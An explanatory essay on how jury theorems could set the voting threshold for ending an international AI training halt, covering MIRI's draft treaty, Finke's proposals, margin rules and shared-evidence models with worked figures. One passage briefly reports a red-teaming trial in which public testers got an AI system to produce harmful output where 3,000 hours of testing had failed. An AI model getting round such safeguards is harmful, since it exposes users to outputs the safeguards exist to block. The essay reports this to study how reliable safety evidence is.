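# Jury Theorems and Votes to End an International AI Halt: Shared Evidence and National Interests

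## What would a vote to end an AI halt decide, and what is a jury theorem?

An international AI halt is an agreement among states that forbids AI training above a set scale until its parties decide otherwise. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such agreements, and in most of them the halt is meant to be temporary. The parties would eventually have to decide whether it is safe to resume that training. A lifting vote is a vote on that question, and the threshold is the number or share of yes votes needed to lift the halt.

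Jury theorems are results in probability theory about how often a group gets a yes-or-no question right by voting. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the oldest in 1785. Under his assumptions, a large group can judge very well by voting even if each member is a mediocre judge. This is appealing for a vote on lifting an AI halt because no government knows for certain whether it is safe to train more powerful AI, but fifteen governments together may know much more than any one of them.

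### What a halt would restrict

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental work, to kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by MIRI's governance team in November 2025, contains a full treaty text. The treaty mainly limits compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. States would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is about a quarter of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues estimate was used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025.

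The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the chips in a monitored facility. It would largely ban research that makes training more efficient, because Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Without the research ban, a fixed compute limit would only slow AI development.

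Others have proposed different controls. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants an international agency to approve large training runs and to allow systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone can guarantee their safety. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* proposes that factories stop making chips suited to training and make only chips that run approved models. It suggests that such a pause could last a decade or more. Lifting it would presumably take time as well, since factories would have to start making training chips again.

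No halt is in force as of early December 2026, though governments are holding talks and companies have made promises. The United States and China have a dialogue on superintelligence. They expect to exchange methods for testing models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After their meeting in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary said the two sides had also agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In September, 22 political leaders issued a nonbinding call for mandatory safety tests and a possible new institution under the United Nations, but Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier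 AI models* (2026) lists neither the United States nor China among the signatories.

The companies have gone a little further on their own. American officials and six firms set dates on 3 December for external audits and internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay that also called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. None of these steps caps the scale of training worldwide, so states would have to agree on a halt before they could vote to end one.

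### Who would decide to end it

Under MIRI's draft, two governments would decide, the United States and China. They are the first members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement, and MIRI's *Summary* says they may remain the only ones. The Council decides by consensus, and without it nothing changes. A technical body proposes new compute limits, but each Council member can veto them. The head of that body can change a limit at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Amending the treaty also requires consensus in the Council. The other parties can send recommendations, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years.

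So a hundred states could join this halt, but only two would have a vote on ending it, and both would have to agree. The agreement has no expiry date. A party can leave on twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. The remaining parties reserve the right to act against it, by force as a last resort, if it then tries to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues leave open what the Council would have to be satisfied of before ending the halt. They suggest a research field with a several-year record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. World leaders might add concerns about unemployment or the concentration of power.

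The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter released in October 2025 by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, also uses scientific consensus as a test. Its signatories want superintelligence development prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Establishing that consensus would require someone to count scientists' views, but neither text specifies who would certify the result or how many scientists could dissent.

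In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) devotes a whole paper to how agreements end, reviewing arms-control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None of them has criteria for voiding the entire treaty. Their drafters provided mainly for a state that wants to leave before the treaty has reached its goal, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

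The decision rules that Finke did find range from the consent of all parties to notice from just one. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows the parties to end a treaty that has no termination clause if all of them consent. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, notice from a single signatory was enough to end the treaty for everyone, and Japan gave that notice. Precedent therefore supports either threshold, and neither rule required anyone to show that the danger had passed.

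Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would draw up the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions must deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the parties would then have to accept them. If the parties cannot agree, they may extend the halt by two years or end it. Finke prefers agreement among the parties to a ruling by the organisation because some signatories will fear AI more than others, and a ruling could be too lax or too strict. In case unanimity is too much to hope for, Finke mentions a variation in which the agreement of a designated subset of signatories would be enough. Of all these proposals, this variation comes closest to a threshold between one signatory and all of them, though Finke does not specify a number.

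Finke also considers a simpler design, a fixed term that ends in a conference where the signatories vote on an extension. It is easy to verify and has good precedent. Finke nevertheless rates its accuracy as low, because AI developers who expected no renewal would spend the last years preparing to race, and everyone with a stake in the outcome would know exactly when to lobby. The designs can also differ in what happens when a vote fails, which matters a great deal for thresholds. If a deadlocked Council keeps the halt going, as in MIRI's draft, the states that want to resume have to assemble the votes, so a two-thirds rule would protect the halt. If the halt lapses unless the parties extend it, the states that want to continue need the votes, and the same rule would endanger it.

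In March 2026, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy and former White House adviser, asked advocates of a halt what standard the two powers would have to meet before resuming, who would decide that they had met it, and what would happen if the two disagreed about whether they had. His questions are quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* Under MIRI's draft, the halt would continue if the parties disagreed, and the party that wanted to resume could either accept this or withdraw and face severe consequences. This rule is clear, but it is not obviously a good way to find out which party is right.

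With only two voters, there may be no good way to learn from a disagreement. Suppose China votes yes, the United States votes no, and an outsider considers them equally good judges. The votes cancel, and the outsider knows no more than before. A disagreement among fifteen voters is more informative, because a vote of eleven to four is stronger evidence than one of eight to seven. Condorcet's theorem is about what one can learn from counts like these.

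### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose fifteen states vote on whether resuming is safe, and the question has a correct answer, yes or no. The states judge independently, and each votes for the correct answer with probability 0.6. That probability is the state's competence. For simplicity, it is the same for every state and whether the correct answer is yes or no. A competence of 0.6 is modest, since guessing by coin toss would give 0.5. How often will the majority be right?

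Three states are enough to show the method. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to choose the state that errs, and each has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, which makes 0.432 in all. The sum is 0.648, already a little better than one state alone. For any odd number n of states with competence p, the probability that the majority is right is

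P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of states that vote correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose those k states. The rest of the expression is the probability of any one such pattern, found by multiplying the states' separate probabilities. This multiplication is valid only if the states' votes are independent.

| Number of voters | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.5 | Competence 0.4 |
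|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 15 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Condorcet's result is that if competence is above one half, a larger odd-numbered group is always more reliable than a smaller one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows without limit.

We can see why by adding two voters to a group of 2k − 1. They can change the result only if the group was divided by a single vote. They make the result wrong if the group was right by one vote and both of them are wrong, and they make it right if the group was wrong by one vote and both of them are right. The probability of the second event minus that of the first is the net gain, C(2k − 1, k) · (p(1 − p))^k · (2p − 1). The gain has the same sign as 2p − 1 because the other factors are positive, so it is positive when p is above one half,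 zero at one half and negative below it.

By the same mechanism, a majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows if each member is right less than half the time. If each state is right with probability 0.4, a majority of fifteen is right only 21 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 2 percent of the time. It would be better to let one state decide alone. Even honest judges can be right less than half the time on a hard question if the signs they all rely on point the wrong way. Condorcet saw this, and was wary of handing difficult questions to large and badly informed assemblies.

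Small differences in competence above one half also matter. A simple majority of fifteen states is right about 65 percent of the time at a competence of 0.55 and 95 percent of the time at 0.7. If the parties want 95 percent confidence before they resume training, they need fifteen states at 0.7 but about 67 at 0.6. Nobody has measured how good governments are at judging the safety of frontier AI, so a figure such as 0.6 is an assumption, and the conclusion is very sensitive to it.

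The theorem requires votes to be independent given the true answer. Suppose France and Japan each have a 0.6 chance of voting correctly. If resuming is safe, Japan's chance of voting yes is 0.6 however France has voted. When the true answer is unknown, their votes are still correlated, because both states are better than chance at finding it. With safe and unsafe equally likely, Japan's chance of voting yes is 0.5 before anyone votes and 0.52 once France has voted yes. States that all rely on the same few laboratories and evaluations would fail the independence condition, since an error in the common source would mislead them together.

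The theorem concerns simple majorities, but the same arithmetic works for other rules. Take MIRI's two-member Council, where either member can veto lifting the halt, and give each member a competence of 0.6. If resuming is unsafe, both members wrongly vote to lift with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If resuming is safe, both vote to lift with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, so the halt stays in place needlessly 64 percent of the time. A simple majority of fifteen has a 21 percent chance of error in either case. The veto therefore slightly lowers the risk of resuming too early but greatly raises the risk of keeping the halt needlessly. Someone who regards extinction as incomparably worse than delay might still want it, but fifteen states could do better on both counts with a stricter threshold than a simple majority. If ten of the fifteen had to vote yes, for instance, the two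 risks would be about 3 percent and 60 percent. Calculations like these make jury theorems tempting as a guide to thresholds.

### Is there a correct answer to vote on?

Jury theorems assume that a vote has a correct answer, and a vote to lift the halt may not have one. "Safe" in such a vote means "safe enough", and how safe is enough depends on what people value. Two governments could both put the chance of a catastrophe after resumption at 2 percent. If one finds that risk intolerable and the other accepts it for the sake of new medicines and faster growth, they will vote on opposite sides without either making a factual error. If the vote is entirely about values, there is no correct answer for states to be competent at finding, and the count shows only what they want.

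Finke runs into the same problem from the practical side. One option in the paper is a council of experts whose approval would relax the halt. The council might estimate the likelihood of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and the halt would end once it no longer lowered that likelihood by much. (Finke's sentence reverses the comparison, which must be a slip.) But a signatory could accept the council's expertise and still reject its verdict. It might care more about mass unemployment than the experts do, or the signatories as a group might be more or less cautious than the council.

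This objection to applying jury theorems seems right for an undivided vote on "should we resume?", but such a vote mixes two questions, and one of them is factual. Whether a catastrophe would follow if training resumed does not depend on anyone's values. The parties could agree on the acceptable level of risk when they sign, and later vote only on whether the actual risk is below it. Similarly, in criminal courts the law sets how sure jurors must be, and the jurors decide whether the evidence makes them that sure.

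The factual question must still specify a harm and a period, as Finke's example does. It also needs a baseline, because a halt has dangers of its own. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. "Would resuming make extinction within 25 years more likely than continuing the halt?" is a different question from "Is resuming safe?", and a state could reasonably answer no to both.

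Finke also suggests a narrower question. The signatories might list technical problems in advance, like the prize problems in mathematics, and have the experts judge only whether someone has solved them. The answers would be easier to check, but they might not show whether a system is safe. Finke describes one trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. It was clear that the system had withstood 3,000 hours of testing, but that was not much of a guide to whether it was safe.

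A jury theorem can apply even if no one can check the correct answer, as long as one exists. This matters because parties that vote to continue the halt will never learn what would have happened if they had ended it. For the same reason, states could not build up a record of right and wrong votes on lifting the halt from which to estimate their competence.

Separating fact from value also has a political drawback. A government that comes to dislike the level of risk it once accepted would still have to vote yes whenever it believed the actual risk was below that level, helping to bring about a decision it now opposes. Finke expects states to see an expert council's verdict as a limit on their sovereignty, and so to be less willing to join. They may well feel the same about a ballot limited to their factual beliefs.

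## How can a jury theorem be turned into an argument for a particular voting threshold?

States should lift the halt only if they are confident enough that resuming is safe. If Condorcet's assumptions hold, the number of yes votes determines how confident they can be. The right threshold is therefore the smallest number of yes votes that makes them confident enough.

This argument is a reconstruction. It applies results by Christian List, a philosopher and political theorist, to AI halts. List proved them with juries and medical tests in mind and does not discuss AI. But anyone deriving a voting threshold from a jury theorem would probably have to argue in roughly this way.

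### How confident should the states be?

The states can make two mistakes. They can resume when it is unsafe, with a loss of L, or keep the halt when resuming would have been safe, with a loss of W. If q is the posterior probability, given the votes, that resuming is safe, then the expected loss is (1 − q) × L from resuming and q × W from waiting. Resuming is therefore better if q/(1 − q) is greater than L/W. If L is 19 times W, the states should resume only if q is above 19/20, or 0.95.

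A required confidence of 0.95 therefore suits someone who thinks that resuming too early is 19 times as bad as waiting needlessly. This ratio is hardly extreme if the danger is extinction, particularly as states that wait needlessly can vote again the next year. Someone who puts the ratio at 999 would require 0.999. The 0.95 figure is conventional, and *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) uses it as an example of how sure a court might have to be before it convicts.

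An ordinary supermajority rule favours whichever option wins by default, and Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, point out that its defenders must justify both this bias and its strength. The gravity of the decision is therefore not enough to justify requiring a large majority. Here a bias towards the halt is justified because ending it wrongly would do more harm than continuing it wrongly. A jury theorem is supposed to determine how strong that bias should be.

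### From a count of votes to a probability

A simple majority of fifteen states with competence 0.6 is right 79 percent of the time, but this figure is an average over narrow and wide majorities. After a vote of eight to seven, the posterior probability that the majority is right is only 0.6, the same as after a single state's vote. After a unanimous yes, it is 0.998. States that know the exact count should therefore rely on it rather than on the average.

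The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that resuming is safe divided by the probability that it is unsafe. If the two are equally likely, the odds are 1. Suppose France would vote yes with probability p if resuming were safe, and with probability 1 − p if it were unsafe. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, a yes vote from France multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 when p is 0.6. A no vote divides the odds by the same number.

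Because the votes are independent, one can repeat this for each state in turn. Every no vote cancels a yes vote, and only the margin m, yes votes minus no votes, is left:

posterior odds = prior odds × (p/(1 − p))^m

Condorcet had this formula for even prior odds, and List (2004), in *On the significance of the absolute margin*, extended it to any prior. To find the margin that gives a required confidence c, set the posterior odds to c/(1 − c) and solve:

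m = log[(c/(1 − c)) / prior odds] / log[p/(1 − p)]

With even prior odds, a competence of 0.6 and a required confidence of 0.95, the margin needed is log 19 / log 1.5, or about 7.3 votes. If all fifteen states vote, the margin must be odd, so the smallest sufficient margin is nine. A vote of twelve to three produces that margin and gives a posterior of 97.5 percent, while a vote of eleven to four gives 94.5 percent, just under the required 95. The threshold is therefore 12 of 15, or 80 percent.

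A threshold of eleven is reliable enough only on average. When eleven or more states vote yes, resuming is safe 95.9 percent of the time, but that average includes the occasional vote of thirteen to two. After a vote of exactly eleven to four, the states would know that they had fallen short of their own standard, yet the rule would still require them to resume. *What is special about the proportion?* (List 2003) warns against this use of "at least" because it discards information and makes the verdict look more reliable than it is.

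The threshold of twelve also depends on the halt continuing by default. If the halt instead lapsed unless the parties extended it, the same standard of confidence would let any four of the fifteen states extend it. A treaty that required a majority for an extension would end the halt after a vote of eight to seven against extending it, at a posterior of 0.6.

### Why a percentage has no fixed meaning

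The formula does not include the total number of voters, so a margin of nine votes is equally strong evidence in a group of any size. The parties would need 12 yes votes out of 15 (80 percent), 55 out of 101 (54 percent), or, if every member of the United Nations took part, 101 out of 193 (52 percent).

A 52 percent majority can be as convincing as an 80 percent one if both win by the same number of votes. In List's example, a jury that votes 507 to 493 for guilt gives more reason to believe the defendant is guilty than a jury that votes 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 votes instead of 12. The 493 votes for innocence cancel 493 of the votes for guilt, which leaves the equivalent of a unanimous jury of 14.

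It follows that a fixed fraction such as two-thirds does not correspond to any particular level of confidence, even if every one of Condorcet's assumptions is true. At a competence of 0.6 and even prior odds, a two-thirds rule would work like this:

| Number of states | Yes votes for two-thirds | Posterior if exactly that many vote yes | Chance of reaching two-thirds if resuming is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
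| 15 | 10 | 88% | 40% |
| 101 | 68 | over 99.9% | 8% |
| 193 | 129 | over 99.9% | 3% |

For fifteen states the rule is too lax, since they wanted 95 percent. For 101 it is absurdly strict. A vote of 68 to 33 would leave about one chance in 1.5 million that resuming was unsafe, and the states would hardly ever produce such a vote even if resuming were safe. (Nobody should believe the one in 1.5 million. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, theorems that make huge groups infallible might be seen as arguments against their own premises.)

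The last column gets worse because about 60 percent of competent states will vote yes if resuming is safe, and the share of yes votes tends to stay closer to 60 percent as the group grows. List proves that if competence is below the required fraction, the chance that a group reaches that fraction falls towards zero as the group grows, even when yes is the right answer. Under a margin rule, larger groups are more likely to approve resuming when it is safe. Fifteen states would then reach a margin of nine only about 9 percent of the time, but 101 states would reach it 89 percent of the time and 193 states 99 percent.

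So even if the argument works, a small group that requires high confidence before resuming will often continue the halt needlessly. Fifteen states that required twelve votes to resume would wrongly do so in only 0.2 percent of votes held when resuming was unsafe, but they would needlessly continue the halt in 91 percent of votes held when resuming was safe. They could reduce this second risk by admitting more states that were equally good judges. Lowering the threshold would also reduce it, but they would no longer have 95 percent confidence.

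Voting thresholds in real constitutions generally don't reflect this. Amendments to the Constitution of the United States need the consent of three-quarters of the states. With thirteen states, that meant ten, a margin of seven. With fifty, it means 38, a margin of 26. (List gives the original margin as five, but this counts only nine states, which is less than three-quarters.) If each state had a competence of 0.6, the rule would have required odds of about 17 to 1 with thirteen states and would require about 38,000 to 1 today, although nobody decided that amendments should be so much more certain.

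List shows that a given percentage of yes votes could be equally strong evidence in groups of any size if competence, p, fell as the group grew according to one exact formula: p = 1/(1 + e^(−k/n)), where n is the number of voters and k is a constant. Each yes vote then multiplies the odds by e^(k/n), so doubling both the group and the margin leaves the posterior unchanged. For states that are right with probability 0.6 in a group of fifteen, competence would have to fall to about 0.515 in a group of 101.

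There is no obvious reason why France should become a worse judge of AI safety because Peru has joined the treaty. List likewise finds it implausible that the American states would become less competent as their number grew. Such a decline would also do little to help someone defend a two-thirds threshold with Condorcet's theorem, because competence would fall so fast that the theorem would fail and larger groups would no longer approach certainty.

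Other reasons for wanting a two-thirds rule have nothing to do with how likely the majority is to be right. The rule protects minorities, and a decision with broad support may be easier to enforce. List accepts that such reasons can justify setting the threshold as a proportion, particularly where a vote has no correct answer.

### How much depends on the states' competence

The thresholds so far assume a competence of 0.6. Here are the thresholds for a required confidence of 0.95 if the states are slightly worse or better judges:

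| Competence | Margin required | 15 states | 101 states | 193 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 14.7 | 15 (100%) | 58 (57%) | 104 (54%) |
| 0.6 | 7.3 | 12 (80%) | 55 (54%) | 101 (52%) |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 10 (67%) | 53 (52%) | 99 (51%) |

For fifteen states, this range of competence gives thresholds from a two-thirds majority to unanimity, the supermajority rules that diplomats would probably consider anyway. Twelve votes is the right threshold only if competence is between about 0.58 and 0.60. Below about 0.55, even a unanimous vote would not be enough.

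Since nobody has measured the states' competence, the parties could easily misjudge it, and the error could be dangerous. Suppose they set the threshold at twelve because they believed competence was 0.6. If it was really 0.55, a vote of twelve to three would leave a 14 percent chance that resuming was unsafe, when they thought they were accepting less than 3 percent.

The number of votes needed also depends on the prior. Someone who starts with a 25 percent probability that resuming is safe needs 13 of the 15 votes, and someone who starts at 10 percent needs 14. Someone who starts below about 4 percent would not reach 0.95 even after a unanimous vote. Many advocates of a halt, including the researchers at MIRI, would presumably start well below even odds, at least until alignment research had made a lot of progress. The parties would have to agree on a prior as well as an acceptable risk,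 and it's hard to see how they could do that without first settling much of what the vote is meant to settle.

One response is to treat the states' competence as unknown and use the vote itself as some evidence about it. *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (Romeijn and Atkinson 2009) does this for juries, starting from the assumption that every competence between 0.5 and 1 is equally likely. A lopsided vote then suggests that the question was easy, and a close vote in a large group suggests that it was hard. In the paper's example, a unanimous jury of ten gives a posterior probability of 99.95 percent that its verdict is correct, whereas a jury of a hundred that votes 56 to 44 gives only 88 percent, even though its margin in votes is larger.

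For the vote to lift the halt, their method gives thresholds of 11 out of 15, 59 out of 101 and 108 out of 193. As the group grows, the required margin rises from 7 to 17 to 23, while the required percentage falls from 73 to 58 to 56, so neither a given margin nor a given percentage is equally strong evidence in groups of different sizes. When competence was known to be 0.6, a margin of nine among 101 states implied a 97.5 percent probability that the majority was right. Under this method, the same margin implies a probability of about 81 percent.

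This seems a more honest way to treat an unknown competence, but it still requires assumptions. Romeijn and Atkinson's starting assumption implies an average competence of 0.75 and rules out states being worse than a coin toss, which is why eleven votes out of fifteen are enough here. A less favorable assumption would raise the threshold.

List's result about margins also requires states to be equally good at recognising safety and danger, and they may well not be. A single alarming test result can demonstrate a danger, but showing that no danger exists is harder. Suppose states vote correctly 70 percent of the time if resuming is unsafe, but only 55 percent of the time if it is safe. A yes vote then multiplies the odds that resuming is safe by 0.55/0.3, or about 1.8, while a no vote multiplies them by 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64. The two votes no longer cancel out, because a yes from such cautious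 voters is stronger evidence than a no.

Among 101 states of this kind, 46 yes votes would be enough for 95 percent confidence that resuming is safe. Most states would have voted to keep the halt, but only about 30 would be expected to vote yes if resuming were unsafe. If the two competences were swapped, so that states recognised safety more reliably than danger, the threshold would rise to 62. The parties would have to know which way their own judgment tends to err before they could choose between 46 and 62.

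## What does a large majority show when every state has seen the same evidence?

The threshold of twelve votes out of fifteen depends on the states judging independently. Suppose instead that all fifteen governments have read the same safety reports, and twelve conclude that resuming is safe. All twelve could be wrong for a single reason, such as a flaw in the tests behind the reports. Adding more governments would not remove the flaw if they read the same reports.

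In Dietrich and List's model, where all voters have the same evidence, voting corrects mistakes in how they read that evidence but cannot correct the evidence itself.

### From the truth to the evidence to the votes

In their example, the wind blows an innocent man's hair to the scene of a crime, and every juror finds the hair compelling evidence of guilt. If each juror had searched the scene separately and found a different clue, a large jury would have many clues, and the hair would hardly matter. But the jurors all hear the same testimony, so enlarging the jury from twelve to a thousand would add no evidence.

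In a diagram of Condorcet's model, an arrow runs from the truth directly to each vote, and nothing else connects the votes. In Dietrich and List's diagram, a single arrow runs from the truth to the body of evidence, and separate arrows run from the evidence to each vote, so the truth can affect the votes only through the evidence.

Shared evidence changes what we must hold fixed for the votes to be independent. Effects of a common cause become independent once we hold fixed the latest cause they share, which is the truth in Condorcet's diagram but the evidence in Dietrich and List's. Someone who knows only the truth can still learn something about Japan's vote from France's, because France's vote is a clue to what the evidence is. Someone who already knows exactly what the evidence is learns nothing more about Japan's vote this way.

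Competence also needs a new meaning. Dietrich and List assume that each body of evidence has an ideal reading, the best anyone could give without knowing the truth. A state's competence is the probability that its vote matches this reading. Evidence is misleading if its ideal reading is wrong, so a competent state can vote wrongly because it has read misleading evidence well.

Assume again that all fifteen states have a competence of 0.6, and assume also that the evidence points to "safe" with probability 0.9 if resuming is safe and 0.2 if it is not. If resuming is unsafe, each state has a 44 percent chance of wrongly voting yes. Suppose we know that resuming is unsafe and see the first ten states all vote yes. The evidence is then almost certainly misleading, and the chance that the eleventh state votes yes rises to 59 percent. Under Condorcet's assumptions, the first ten votes would not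 change that chance.

The arrow from the truth to the evidence does not have to represent causation. Buying a gun is evidence of murder although it comes before the crime. Similarly, a new method for controlling AI systems could be evidence that resuming is safe because it makes resuming safe. Dietrich and List's results also hold in these cases, provided that only the evidence connects the truth to the votes. Each state does not have to have read all the evidence. If France has read only the technical reports and Japan only the summaries, the model still applies as long as neither knows anything from outside the common body of evidence.

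However, the votes must not affect which answer is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of a bank run, which people can cause by predicting it. A vote to lift the halt could have a similar problem. If states that voted no then refused to help monitor AI training, resuming might be more dangerous after a vote of eight to seven than after a unanimous one. The parties could avoid this by specifying in the question what monitoring there would be.

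### How much can the vote establish?

Dietrich and List's main theorem is that, as the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority matches the ideal reading of the evidence approaches 1, as Condorcet would expect. But the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence is not misleading. In the example, if resuming is unsafe, a simple majority among fifteen states is right 67 percent of the time and among 101 states about 79 percent, and no group can do better than 80 percent. If resuming is safe, the limit is 90 percent.

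In the classical model, a vote with margin m multiplied the odds that resuming was safe by (p/(1 − p))^m. Call this factor K. Here K multiplies only the odds that the evidence points to "safe", and the evidence can do that whether or not resuming is safe. Write a for the probability that it does so if resuming is safe, and b for the probability that it does so if resuming is unsafe. Then, in odds, Dietrich and List's formula is

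posterior odds = prior odds × (aK + 1 − a) / (bK + 1 − b)

If the evidence never misled anyone, a would be 1 and b would be 0, and we would be back to the classical formula. With a = 0.9, b = 0.2 and even prior odds, fifteen states get these results:

| Yes votes out of 15 | Chance that the evidence points to "safe" | Chance that resuming is safe | Same chance in the classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
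| 8 | 65% | 57% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 75% | 88% |
| 12 | 98% | 80% | 97% |
| 15 | 99.8% | 82% | 99.8% |

After a vote of twelve to three, one can be 98 percent sure that the evidence points to "safe", so three more yes votes would raise that confidence only slightly. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the evidence is misleading, and more agreement among the states cannot reduce that doubt.

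As K grows, the fraction in the formula approaches a/b, here 4.5. That gives a posterior of 82 percent, the most that any vote can produce, even a unanimous vote of every country. If the parties require 95 percent, no voting threshold can meet that requirement. Dietrich and List draw the same conclusion about courts, where even a unanimous jury of ten million might be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

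The limit doesn't depend on how competently states read the evidence. States that read it correctly 60 percent of the time are right about safety only 57 percent of the time. If they read it correctly about 64 percent of the time, they would be right about safety 60 percent of the time, as in the classical example, but a unanimous vote would still leave the posterior at 82 percent. The limit would be the same for a few states that read the evidence very well as for many that read it less well.

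A unanimous vote is almost no stronger as evidence than a vote of 61 to 40. Among 101 states, both give a posterior of 82 percent, to the nearest percentage point. Unanimity is also unlikely in a large group, because when the evidence points to "safe", only about 60 percent of the states will read it that way.

To get above 95 percent from even prior odds, the parties would need a/b to be greater than 19. Making safe systems look safe more reliably would hardly help. With b at 0.2, raising a from 0.9 to 1 lifts the limit only from 82 to 83 percent. The limit depends mainly on b, how often the evidence is reassuring when resuming is in fact dangerous. With a at 0.9, b would have to be below about 5 percent for any majority, however large, to be enough, and below about 2 percent for a vote of twelve to three to be enough. If b stayed at 0.2, the parties would need a prior of at least 81 percent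 before anyone voted.

Shared evidence also undermines the case for admitting more states. Fifteen states that required twelve yes votes would now wrongly resume in about 2 percent of the cases where resuming was unsafe, instead of 0.2 percent, because the evidence sometimes misleads most of them at once. If 101 states required the same margin of nine votes, they would resume in about 18 percent of unsafe cases, even though the rule was meant to give the same protection in groups of any size. A large group reaches that margin almost every time the evidence points to "safe", including when the evidence is misleading, while a small group rarely reaches it.

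### Could a larger majority show more than this?

The limit of 82 percent depends partly on what a yes vote means. Dietrich and List allow the ideal observer to vote yes only if the evidence makes the claim sufficiently probable, and the parties could choose that threshold. In the example, a yes seems to mean only that the evidence favours safety. If states were instead told to vote yes only when the evidence made safety more than 95 percent likely, a yes from the ideal observer would meet the required confidence by definition, and a large enough majority could establish that the evidence was this strong.

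Asking states whether the evidence justifies 95 percent confidence seems better than asking which way it points, but it does not make the evidence any stronger. The question is also harder, and states that can tell which way the evidence points may be much worse at judging whether it justifies that much confidence. If no evidence available in the year of the vote could justify it, the ideal vote would be no, and states that voted yes would be misreading the evidence.

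A large majority can also be informative if states are better at reading some bodies of evidence than others. The formula assumes that they read all evidence equally well, but Dietrich and List's more general model lets their competence vary. It might be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is confusing. A large majority would then suggest that the evidence was clear, and clear evidence may be misleading less often.

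Suppose clear evidence of safety appears in 45 percent of safe cases and 2 percent of unsafe ones, and ambiguous evidence of safety appears in 45 percent of safe cases and 18 percent of unsafe ones. The totals are still 90 and 20 percent. But a unanimous vote of fifteen states would now raise the posterior probability of safety to about 96 percent, because such a vote would be very unlikely unless the evidence was clear. So the finding that unanimity adds almost nothing does not hold for all shared evidence.

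This conclusion depends entirely on the 2 percent figure, though. The hair at the crime scene fooled everyone because it was perfectly clear but misleading. A safety test with an unnoticed flaw may likewise give results that look as clear as those of a good test. States could rely on near-unanimity only if they had some reason to think that clear evidence of safety was rarely misleading, and the vote couldn't provide that reason.

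### Why not simply assume independence and competence?

Condorcet's theorem may not apply even if governments are competent on the whole and secret ballots would stop them from copying each other. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) argues that defending the theorem with both claims relies on two different ideas of probability.

A 0.6 probability that France is right could mean that France would correctly judge about sixty out of a hundred questions about the safety of new technologies. This is plausible enough, because most evidence is not misleading. But the evidence on some of those questions will be misleading, and on those France and Japan will tend to be wrong together. So if we count across many questions, the states can be competent, but their votes won't be independent.

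Or we could hold one question and its evidence fixed, and imagine France judging it again and again, with officials who are sometimes attentive and sometimes tired. Since the evidence no longer varies, France's lapses don't help us predict Japan's, and the votes are independent. But we no longer have a reason to think France is more likely to be right than wrong. In the running example, it is right with probability 0.6 if the evidence is sound and 0.4 if it is misleading. To know which probability applies, we would have to know whether the evidence is misleading, which Dietrich suggests may be even harder than answering the original question.

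The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Both hold for a question on which the evidence could not mislead, so they are logically consistent. But for most real questions, the more shared circumstances we hold fixed to secure independence, the less we can assume about competence.

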